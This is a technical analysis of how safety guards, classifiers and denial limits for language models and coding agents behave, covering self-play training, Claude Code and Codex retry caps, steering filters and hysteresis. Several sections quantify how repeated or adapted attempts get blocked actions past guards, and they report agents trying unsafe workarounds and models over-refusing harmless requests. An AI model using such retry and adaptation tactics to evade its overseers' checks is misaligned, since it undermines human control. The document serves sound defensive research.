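A guard can adapt its weights as well as its strength. Dai and colleagues retrained their cost model in each round, using answers from the latest policy and new prompts from human attackers. The first cost model correctly classified 95.6 percent of its test answers as safe or unsafe, and the next two about 85 percent. The later tests probably contained harder cases, since the policy had already learned to avoid the obvious ones. Three rounds are too few to reveal a slow cycle.

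Researchers also train an automated attacker together with the policy, which they call the defender. This pair can cycle for the same reason as a policy and its multiplier. Suppose there are two styles of attack, A and B, and defending better against one weakens the defence against the other. Let x be the defender's extra attention to style A, and y the attacker's extra use of it. The defender shifts towards the style the attacker uses more, so dx/dt = y. The attacker shifts away from the style the defender covers more, so dy/dt = −x. These equations describe the same frictionless spring.

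The cycle depends on the defender forgetting how to resist style A as it learns to resist style B. If it can retain both defenses, its coverage grows and the attacker runs out of options. Including old attacks in the training mix should therefore help, and Dai and colleagues did keep prompts that their model already handled well.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found steady improvement rather than a cycle. The defender did poorly at first, then improved as the attacker succeeded less often. A defender trained alone against a fixed set of attacks became almost perfectly harmless much sooner, but it overfitted to those attacks and did worse on unfamiliar tests. An attacker trained alone kept beating its fixed opponent, but only about 60 percent of its rewritten prompts stayed faithful to the original request.

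If only harmlessness earns reward, joint training can also settle on a defender that refuses everything, since no attack can then succeed. In the same experiments, two Llama models trained without private written reasoning, which the opponent can't see, complied with only 53 and 47 percent of harmless requests. Adding private reasoning reduced the problem. It made little difference for the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which complied with 96.9 percent of harmless requests with private reasoning and 94.8 percent without.

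The attacker can collapse into refusal too. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) warns of this when the attacker and defender share weights, because training the defender to refuse harmful requests can also teach the attacker not to write them. Its method, AdvGame, trains two separate models with goals that are not exact opposites. To make training more robust, it can also reward each model based on which of two answers a judge prefers, instead of scoring each answer separately.

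## What happens when a deployed agent is blocked again and again?

If a refusal ends the session, the agent cannot try again, so no oscillation can occur. Most guards for agents instead return the denial as text, and the agent, which still has a task to finish, reads it and proposes something else. The weights of both models stay fixed during a session, so what happens next depends on how the agent responds to the denial and how many denials the system allows.

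### Claude Code's classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, most actions skip the classifier, including file reads and edits inside the project. The classifier mainly reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. According to Anthropic's engineering post, it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool outputs, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

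The check has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier goes over the same material again and reasons before it decides. The post gives these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
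| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised in an honest attempt to finish the task. The classifier's second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12 to 7 percent.

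When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Claude Code strips tool results from the classifier's input, so that input presumably includes the agent's earlier attempts but not the denials.

### Three denials in a row, or twenty in total

Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, confirms the limits in the engineering post. Auto mode pauses and prompts the user after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, and it resumes if the user approves the action. Users can't change either limit, and the session total resets only after it reaches 20 and triggers a pause.

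After the pause, a person decides, and may be a weaker judge than the classifier. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. They stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while the classifier stopped 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Prompts are rare in auto mode, so one that follows three denials may get more attention than the prompts in the study. Even so, an agent that keeps trying after denials may get its request reviewed by a person who is more lenient than the classifier.

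According to the engineering post, Claude Code used to end an unattended run, where nobody is there to answer a prompt, when it reached a limit. Under the current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent now keeps working, so the limits no longer cap the number of attempts in these runs.

### Codex and its reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most commands in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network. When Codex asks to run something outside the sandbox, a second agent reviews the request. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the main agent's visible messages and tool outputs, and it can look things up before deciding. It has more context than Anthropic's classifier, but it also reads more text that an attacker or the main agent could have shaped.

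After a denial, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and instructs it not to seek the same outcome through a workaround. The agent may continue with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise it must stop and ask the user.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Longer limit | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| At the limit, with a user present | Asks the user | Ends the turn |

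Of the longer limits, a cap on total denials per session eventually stops any agent that keeps being denied, however slowly the denials accumulate, while a cap on denials within a moving window stops only an agent that is denied often. The moving window therefore suits long sessions with honest agents better.

Long runs of denials seem to be uncommon in ordinary work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. In the seven cases where the reviewer denied the action, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

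Research systems use similar rules. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guard for agents that operate a computer explains each block, and the agent revises its action from the same state, up to a fixed number of retries. *AC4A* (2026) lets developers choose among four responses to a denial, including having the agent ask the user for the missing permission or retry until the system has set it automatically.

### How much does another try help?

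Suppose a guard misses a dangerous action 1 percent of the time and every attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 3.0 percent after 3 attempts, 18.2 percent after 20 and 39.5 percent after 50. Stopping an agent after three denials therefore keeps the risk low only if the guard rarely errs. At a miss rate of 17 percent, at least one of three attempts would get through 43 percent of the time.

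Real attempts are not independent, and the dependence can make retries either less or more effective. All four cases below start with the same 1 percent chance:

| | 1 try | 3 tries | 20 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every try has an independent 1% chance | 1.0% | 3.0% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| One action in 10 has a 10% chance per try, the rest none | 1.0% | 2.7% | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| One action in 100 always passes, the rest never | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
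| The agent adapts, and its chance rises by one point per try | 1.0% | 5.9% | 89.6% | over 99.9% |

Retries help little when the guard's errors have a fixed cause. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The user's words stay in the conversation, so the classifier would probably make the same mistake again. Likewise, if it refuses an action for lack of permission, it will probably refuse it again until the user says something new.

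An agent that adapts reads the denial and changes its proposal. The new proposal may be safer, or it may only be one that the guard is more likely to miss. An honest agent needs the reason for a denial to find an acceptable path, but a compromised agent can use the same reason to work out what to change.

### How often the same prompt gets a different answer

Chance also affects what the policy proposes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a model's own refusals change when only the sampling changes. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the temperature sets how random a model's word choices are). Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

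The label changed at least once on 18 to 28 percent of prompts, depending on the model. Across five answers at the same temperature, it changed on an average of 7.8 percent of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1. Some of these changes were between refusals and partial answers. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of prompts whose label changed across all 20 answers fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent.

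Repeated attempts were also far from independent. Llama 3.1 8B refused in 83.1 percent of its answers. If every prompt had the same independent chance of a refusal, only about 2.5 percent of prompts would draw 20 refusals out of 20, but 68 percent of prompts got the same label all 20 times. The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed for 89 percent of the copyright prompts, compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts.

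Asking again therefore fails on most prompts and works quickly on a few. Across the four models, only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt produced any compliant answer. For those 454, the median expected number of tries before the first compliant answer was two.

The model that labelled the answers was also inconsistent, labelling the two answers differently in 0.44 percent of identical pairs from Llama and 3.61 percent of those from Qwen 2.5. If a guard built on a language model varies in the same way, an agent could occasionally get a blocked action through by repeating it exactly. However, the labelling model ran at temperature 1, and a developer could run a guard at a lower temperature.

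These rates come from small models and fresh prompts, but an agent that retries within a session can see its earlier denial. Larger models may also be more consistent, since *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* found few requests that were evenly split between refusal and compliance.

### Do agents keep trying?

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, counted retries directly. Their guard checks each tool call against formal rules, such as one requiring a customer to confirm an exchange before the agent makes it. They tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on simulated customer-service tasks with two kinds of denial message. One kind included only the fact that the call had not run, while the other also included the broken rule and a hint.

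| | Bare denial | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct denied actions | 620 | 526 |
| Repeated attempts (the difference) | 363 | 193 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The explanation cut repeated attempts by almost half. The rise in recoveries was statistically significant, but the rise in completed tasks was not. Each task ran only once per condition, with random sampling, so chance may account for part of the differences.

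None of the blocked calls ran, and because this guard follows fixed rules, repeating one achieves nothing unless the circumstances change. An agent that keeps repeating the same call resembles the robot that stalls at an obstacle. To oscillate, it would have to turn to something permitted and then return to the blocked call, but totals like these don't show the order of events.

Loops can be much longer than the 1.6 attempts per denied action that these models averaged after a bare denial. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents under a strict security policy, and they were blocked at least once in a third of the 2,051 trials. Agents were denied an average of 10.5 times in trials where they hit the network block, compared with 1.4 times in trials where they lacked a privilege. One plausible reason is that agents treat a failed connection as a temporary fault but a missing privilege as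 a rule. Some of the repeats may also come from programs, such as package installers, that retry automatically.

The wording of a refusal may therefore matter as much as the number of refusals allowed. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a model, warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. It recommends stating who or what refused the action and that it did not run. Results from Sankar and colleagues, who tested a different wording, support giving more information. The guide leaves open how many refusals should end a turn and whether models retry a refused action in another form.

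Persistence can also become a safety problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found that coding agents facing a permanent obstacle sometimes tried unsafe workarounds, in up to 18.0 percent of runs for one model. Giving the agents a way to report that they were stuck largely prevented this.

### What denial limits cost honest users

If Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of the harmless actions it checks, a session with 500 such actions will contain two false denials on average. The user would reach the limit of 20 denials only after about 5,000 actions. If the errors were independent, the chance that three given consecutive harmless actions would all be blocked would be about 1 in 16 million. With the first stage alone, the user would reach 20 denials after about 235 actions, and the chance of three in a row would be about 1 in 1,600. The second stage therefore makes such low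 limits practical.

Honest users still reach the limits, because false alarms come in clusters. Anthropic attributes repeated blocks mostly to missing context about a user's systems. For example, if the classifier has no information that a storage bucket belongs to the user's company, it blocks one upload there and then the next for the same reason. Three such mistakes add as much to the block count as three attempts at data theft.

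Anthropic recommends that users list their trusted systems in the settings if the guard keeps denying actions for the same destination. Users can also approve a blocked action in conversation, but they have to be specific. "You can force-push" is not enough, because the user must also name the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. An approval normally covers one action, and some rules apply whatever the user says.

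A low limit also stops agents that would have recovered, such as one that would have found an acceptable solution on its fourth try but was stopped after its third. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex went on to find an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials.

Guards with exact rules also raise false alarms. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written company policies into automatic checks, reports two. In the first, a draft rule for a shop blocked a list of tools until the customer had proved their identity, but the list included the tools for looking customers up. The rule would have stopped every conversation, so a repair step removed the lookup tools from the list. In the second, an airline customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's first attempt failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the guard blocked it because the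 first attempt had used up the confirmation, and the agent transferred the customer to a person. *NOMOS* defends this block, arguing that an agent that silently retries can drift away from what the customer approved.

### Recovery instead of refusal

When a guard blocks a call, it can also propose a corrected one. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small correction to a blocked call, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. It found a permitted correction for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong values in a call, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. They ran it after the sessions had ended, so the agents never received the corrections.

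The guard that Pandya and colleagues built, called ReGuard, takes over from the agent. Its decisions rest on a *safety value function*:

V(z) = max over policies of [min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t)].

Here z is the guard's internal representation of the situation, based on a text description; s_t is the true state at time t; and ℓ is the distance to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. V is the smallest value ℓ will reach if the system does its best to stay safe from now on.

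Suppose a car is 3 metres from an obstacle. If the best available steering clears the obstacle by 1 metre, V is 1. If the car is heading straight at the obstacle and even the sharpest turn would end half a metre inside it, V is −0.5. A guard that measures only the current distance would give both cases the same score.

ReGuard computes the corresponding value for each action the agent proposes, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. When that value is no longer positive, ReGuard switches to a fallback policy, which chooses the action with the highest value. Pandya and colleagues trained the monitor and the fallback together by reinforcement learning, using outcomes in a simulator. The guard is a language model with 1 billion parameters.

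They tested it in three settings:

- **Driving.** The model read a description of the road and steered left, right or straight ahead. When ReGuard steered throughout, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, managed 39.5 percent. A comparison system with direct access to the simulator's true state managed 85.2 percent.
- **Shopping.** The model could remove up to five items to bring a cart under a $50 budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o, while the small model that ReGuard was built on succeeded with five.
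- **Advice to a driver.** The guard wrote sentences to another language model that played a human driver. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent, and from 26.4 to 41.6 percent with a driver who heeded only urgent advice. The guard received the correct steering action in its prompt, so this tested its ability to persuade more than its judgement.

For comparison with guards that only flag and block, the researchers retrained LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, on the driving task. It had the lowest failure rate because it ended each run before the crash, which a real car can't do. Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard barely improved its success rate. The classifier had learned only whether the next action would cause a crash, so by the time it intervened, recovery was often impossible. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three driving agents.

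However, its monitor flagged in advance only 56 percent of the proposed actions from which the fallback then failed to recover. The method also needs a simulator that shows which actions lead to harm, and many office or coding tasks don't have one.

The design Pandya and colleagues used meets the conditions for chattering, though they did not measure oscillation. If the agent keeps steering towards an obstacle, the fallback turns the car away until the value is positive again. The agent then regains control and can turn back towards the obstacle. The switch between the two is abrupt, and the simulation runs in discrete steps.

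## Do margins, hysteresis and smoothing work in guards for language models?

Developers have already built versions of most control remedies into language models and their guards, and most of these made the models safer or more accurate in tests. Whether they reduce oscillation is largely unknown, because the tests measured successful attacks, refusals, mistakes and cost, but not how often a guard switched on and off. The one exception is a steering method whose developers looked at overshoot, but from layer to layer inside the model rather than at the refusal boundary.

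### A barrier with a guaranteed margin

Barrier methods treat the model's internal state as a point that moves as the model generates text. A filter limits how fast that point can approach states that a classifier marks as unsafe.

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* applies this idea to a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and treats its layers as moments in time. A toxicity classifier scores the last token, and the clearance h is a signed margin equal to the threshold minus that score. The filter can adjust only the first token, which influences the last one through the attention mechanism. Its corrections therefore affect the clearance indirectly, much as thrust changes a drone's speed before its height.

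To keep the text a fixed distance from the threshold, the filter uses a function that becomes infinite at a chosen minimum clearance ε:

V(h) = log(h/(h − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at a clearance of 0.3, 1.10 at 0.15 and 4.62 at 0.101. The filter makes the smallest correction that guarantees

dV/dt ≤ −β(V(h) − V(h_c)),

where h_c is a target clearance above ε, and β sets how quickly the filter restores it.

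The proof relies on V rising as the clearance h shrinks and becoming infinite at ε. When h is below h_c, V is above V(h_c), so V has to fall and h has to grow. When h is above h_c, it may shrink, but only slowly once it is near h_c. The clearance can't fall to ε because V would have to become infinite, which is impossible if V is falling. The clearance therefore never drops below h_c or its starting value, whichever is smaller.

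This proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, the classifier is smooth, and the text starts with enough clearance and isn't losing it too fast. It also assumes that the first token keeps some influence on the score and that corrections can be any size. Where the first token has little influence, the corrections can become very large. A similar weakness made the drone's thrust swing back and forth when its filter ran in steps. The proof leaves out the fact that real language models have separate layers and pick tokens at random.

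The simulation had only two tokens moving on a circle, with a threshold of 0.5, ε = 0.1 and h_c = 0.3. It compared the new filter with an ordinary barrier filter over 150 runs, and then over 40 runs at each level of a disturbance designed to cause failures.

| | Ordinary barrier | Barrier with margin |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the threshold | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Crossed the threshold, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
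| Crossed the threshold, disturbance of 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Crossed the threshold, disturbance of 0.20 | 78% | 65% |
| Typical size of the correction | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The margin clearly helped against the smaller disturbance, but much less against the larger one. Even without disturbance, two of the 150 runs (1.3 percent) came closer to the threshold than ε, which the theorem rules out. This is probably because the simulation updated its corrections in steps, and the required correction changes very steeply near ε. Nobody has rerun the simulation with smaller steps to confirm this.

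The corrections were also, on average, about 56 times as large as the ordinary filter's. An average size can't distinguish a strong, steady push from one that keeps reversing. The correction's rate of change, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used for drones, would have shown the difference. It would have been worth measuring because a steep correction that updates in steps is a well-known cause of chattering.

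### BarrierSteer on real models

*BarrierSteer* works on real language models and corrects the state token by token. Its classifier is a small neural network that takes the model's activations at layer 20 as input. In training, the network learns to give safe states a score b of at least 0 and unsafe ones a score below −ε. When the language model runs, the cutoff is 0, so the margin ε affects how the classifier is trained but provides no buffer around the threshold.

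The filter compares the current state with the previous one to see which way the text is moving. If the state has a negative score, the filter finds the movement u closest to the actual one that satisfies

∇b · u + αb ≥ 0,

where ∇b is the direction in which the score rises fastest and α is the strength of the correction. Under the method's simplified model of how the state moves, each token then removes at least a share α of the violation. At α = 0.01, halving a violation takes up to 69 tokens. At 0.1 it takes about seven, and at 1 the state is back at the boundary in a single step.

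In this simplified model, the correction alone overshoots only if α is above 1, and the swings grow only if α is above 2. None of the tested settings went above 1. This is only weak evidence that the correction won't overshoot in practice, because the real classifier is curved and the real state jumps from token to token.

The table shows how different strengths affected Qwen2-1.5B, a small model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the attack against the defended model. MMLU tests general knowledge.

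| Strength α | Standard attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.9% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2 |
| 1 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8 |

A gentle correction stopped nearly all the standard attacks, but the model's score on school maths problems fell from 24.9 to 13.0, although the paper describes utility as preserved. The other three models in the comparison kept nearly all of their maths ability. Stronger corrections stopped more of the adaptive attacks but made the model refuse most harmless prompts, much as a wide ramp interferes with safe states.

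Adaptive attacks remained a problem for some of the larger models. At α = 0.01, they succeeded 53 percent of the time against Gemma-2-9B, compared with 70 percent without steering, though this figure varied widely between runs.

A fixed correction triggered by the same classifier worked much less well than the computed one, so the benefit came from the size and direction of each correction as well as from detecting unsafe states. The reported results cover attacks, refusals and ability, but not how often the steering turned on and off within an answer. With a cutoff of exactly 0, a state hovering around that value could trigger the steering on every other token.

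### Two thresholds instead of one

Suppose a guard's scores for successive proposals are 0.48, 0.52, 0.49, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.51. With a single threshold of 0.5, the guard switches five times. With one threshold of 0.55 for switching on and another of 0.45 for switching off, it never switches.

With that pair, a safety guard that starts switched off lets through the proposals at 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, which the single threshold would have caught. Switching on at 0.5 and off at 0.45 avoids this, because the guard switches on at 0.52 and stays on. The trade-off for this steadier behaviour is that the guard also stops the proposals at 0.49 and 0.47.

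*HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests hysteresis in a system that corrects mistakes rather than unsafe text. Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture. One remedy, contrastive decoding, compares the model's word predictions with those it makes from a distorted input, then lowers the probability of words that the distortion makes more likely. If it is used on every token, it can also spoil correct descriptions.

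HALMES turns this correction on only when a small network detects warning signs in the model's attention patterns. It uses hysteresis and also requires the score to pass a threshold a preset number of times before the correction switches on or off, which works like a short dwell time.

Hu and colleagues varied the gap between the thresholds with one model and one type of contrastive decoding:

| Gap between thresholds | Descriptions with an invented object | Invented objects, as a share of those mentioned |
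|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 8.8% |
| 0.10 | 31% | 7.3% |
| 0.15 | 46% | 8.9% |

This is thin evidence for hysteresis. Only the gap of 0.10 did better than no gap, while gaps of 0.05 and 0.15 did worse for no obvious reason. The percentages of flawed descriptions are all whole numbers, which suggests a sample of about 100 images, so a difference of 10 points could well be chance. Changing the gap also means changing at least one threshold, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the gap. Hu and colleagues used the gap of 0.10 in their main experiments.

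Hysteresis is supposed to work by reducing flicker, but the comparison doesn't include a count of switches. Another experiment in the same paper gives an indirect hint about whether flicker matters. Hu and colleagues turned the correction on for a random half of the tokens, and separately in alternating blocks of five tokens on and five off. Random switching changes state about five times in every ten tokens, and the blocks only twice. Yet the share of invented objects was 13.9 percent with random switching and 14.3 percent with blocks.

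HALMES itself, which had the correction on for roughly 70 percent of tokens, reduced the share to 12.3 percent, compared with 13.1 percent when the correction was always on. The experiment used only 100 images and wasn't designed to test switching, but it suggests that rapid switching did little harm here and that having the correction on at the right moments mattered more. If so, hysteresis would have had little harm to prevent in this task.

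### Averaging a score over several tokens

Anthropic guards its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer version of this guard, which includes a probe that reads the model's activations and produces a score at every token. During training, the guard averages the scores over the latest 16 tokens. In use, it keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

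The averaging is meant to prevent false alarms. A single flag blocks the rest of the answer, so without averaging, one stray high score could stop a harmless reply. The guard also can't chatter within an answer, because it never switches off after a flag and the text can't return to the boundary.

Averaging makes the guard slower. Suppose the score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 and stays there. After n tokens, a 16-token average is

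0.1 + 0.8 × n/16,

which reaches 0.5 only after eight tokens. A running average with the same typical age of information would need six.

The real guard averages *logits*, the raw scores before it converts them to probabilities, and this can lengthen the delay. When the score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, the delay is still eight tokens, because the corresponding logits are −2.2 and +2.2. But if the earlier text scored 0.01, a logit of −4.6, the average takes 11 tokens to reach the equivalent of 0.5. The guard takes longer to react the more harmless the text looked before the jump.

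Eight or eleven tokens are a small part of a weapons recipe that runs to several hundred, but they could matter a great deal for an agent, because a command that deletes a directory may be shorter than the averaging window. A guard for commands would do better to score each whole command before it runs.

In Anthropic's tests on about 7,000 recorded conversations with attackers, averaging made the probe harder to get past at the same refusal rate. Averaging worked best with a training method that concentrates on the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. Cunningham and colleagues measured successful attacks. They had no reason to measure switching, because the guard switches only once.

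### Sending suspicious cases to a second classifier

The same system uses a cascade in which the probe checks everything and a larger classifier also examines conversations whose probe score passes a fairly low threshold. The guard then bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two logits, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. About 5.5 percent of traffic reaches the classifier, and the guard refuses roughly one in 110 of those cases.

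A cascade has two thresholds, like hysteresis, but no memory of its earlier state. Its advantage is that the threshold crossed most often has mild consequences. If a score hovers around the escalation threshold, the guard uses extra computing time and the user notices nothing. The combined score still has a cutoff, though, and nearly identical conversations could fall on opposite sides of it.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. Testers looked for attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, and each such attack counts as a serious weakness in the table.

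| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of question and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and convincing. The safety ranking is less certain, because the last three rates are based on two, five and one weaknesses, and the versions protected different Claude models. Outside the main test, expert attackers also defeated one version with a cascade, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

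The paper's headline result compares a refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent that Anthropic published for its original system in 2025. In the like-for-like table, however, the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent, and the final version refused slightly more than the two versions before it. Most of the drop from 0.38 percent therefore can't be due to averaging or the cascade.

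### Steering with a feedback controller

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. To make text less toxic, for example, a developer adds the difference between the model's average activations on harmless and toxic examples. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that this amounts to proportional control, which leaves some error.

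Their PID Steering adds an integral and a derivative part. At layer k the steering vector is

u(k) = K_P · r(k) + K_I · [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + K_D · [r(k) − r(k − 1)],

where r(k) is the difference between the desired and the actual average activations at that layer. The K's are strengths, as in the controllers that Stooke and colleagues used during training.

A simple example with a single number shows why this can overshoot. Suppose the error starts at 1, each layer adds 0.1, and a proportional correction removes half of the existing error. The error goes from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and settles at 0.2. Adding an integral term of strength 0.1, which acts on the sum of past errors, would eventually remove the remaining 0.2. But that sum is still large when the error reaches zero, so the error falls to −0.16 at the seventh layer before returning to zero.

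Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted the error across the layers of an untrained 150-layer network and a working 3-billion-parameter model. Proportional steering left a constant error. Adding the integral part removed it but caused a large overshoot, and adding the derivative part greatly reduced the overshoot. In their toxicity tests, a strong integral part with too little proportional correction also gave worse results, and adding a small derivative part fixed this.

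The effect on the text itself was more modest. On 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, PID Steering cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.2 to 0.5 percent for Gemma2-2B and from 5.8 to 0.7 percent for Llama3-8B. The best steering without the extra parts reached 0.7 and 1.2 percent, and results typically varied between runs by 0.2 to 0.5 points. General knowledge scores fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points compared with the original models.

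Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring oscillation, but it concerns a different loop, in which the swing happens across the network's layers as it processes a prompt. It does not cover text that turns towards a forbidden subject and away again, or an agent that repeats a blocked command.

PID Steering also has less feedback than its name suggests. The developer computes the vectors in advance from average errors on example prompts, and the model applies the same vectors to every new prompt. The method doesn't measure or correct drift in a particular answer.

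### Partial help instead of refusal

The closest equivalent of a ramp in a model's answers is to give less detail as a request becomes more dangerous. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this with a method called safe-completions.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a small change in wording switching a model from a full answer to a refusal. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a question about igniting fireworks from a distance when it was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused when asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

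Older training rewarded o3 for correctly deciding whether to comply or refuse. The new method scores the answer itself, with the reward

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes safe alternatives and a clear explanation of why the model can't do more.

Suppose a complete answer to a risky question has h = 1 and s = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets a reward of 0.1, and a general overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6. If the model adds a few details that are slightly too specific, h might rise to 0.8 while s falls to 0.5, and the reward drops to 0.4. The most useful answer that stays within the rules therefore gets the highest reward.

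In a controlled experiment, OpenAI used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two models that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe-completions. The model trained with safe-completions was safer on ambiguous requests, slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, mainly because they offered warnings and alternatives instead of a flat refusal.

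Human reviewers, who didn't have OpenAI's rules, compared answers to 2,000 prompts:

| | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment: rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled experiment: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The mistakes also became less serious. On questions about dangerous biology, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so safe-completions may account for only part of this gap.

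*ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the refusal boundary where it is and steers the text of a refusal towards explanations and constructive alternatives. The jump at the boundary remains, but the user or agent has an option other than trying again.

Both methods change what the policy proposes, so neither is a guard. OpenAI's evaluation scored each answer separately. It didn't test whether small changes in wording still cause large changes in the answer, or what happens when a user keeps asking for a little more.

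A ramp can let a steady push hold a system beyond the boundary, so a persistent user is a risk. If such a user gets slightly more detail with each request, the conversation might also settle beyond the boundary, at a level of detail that no single answer would have reached. A developer could check for this by scoring everything the model has revealed over the conversation.
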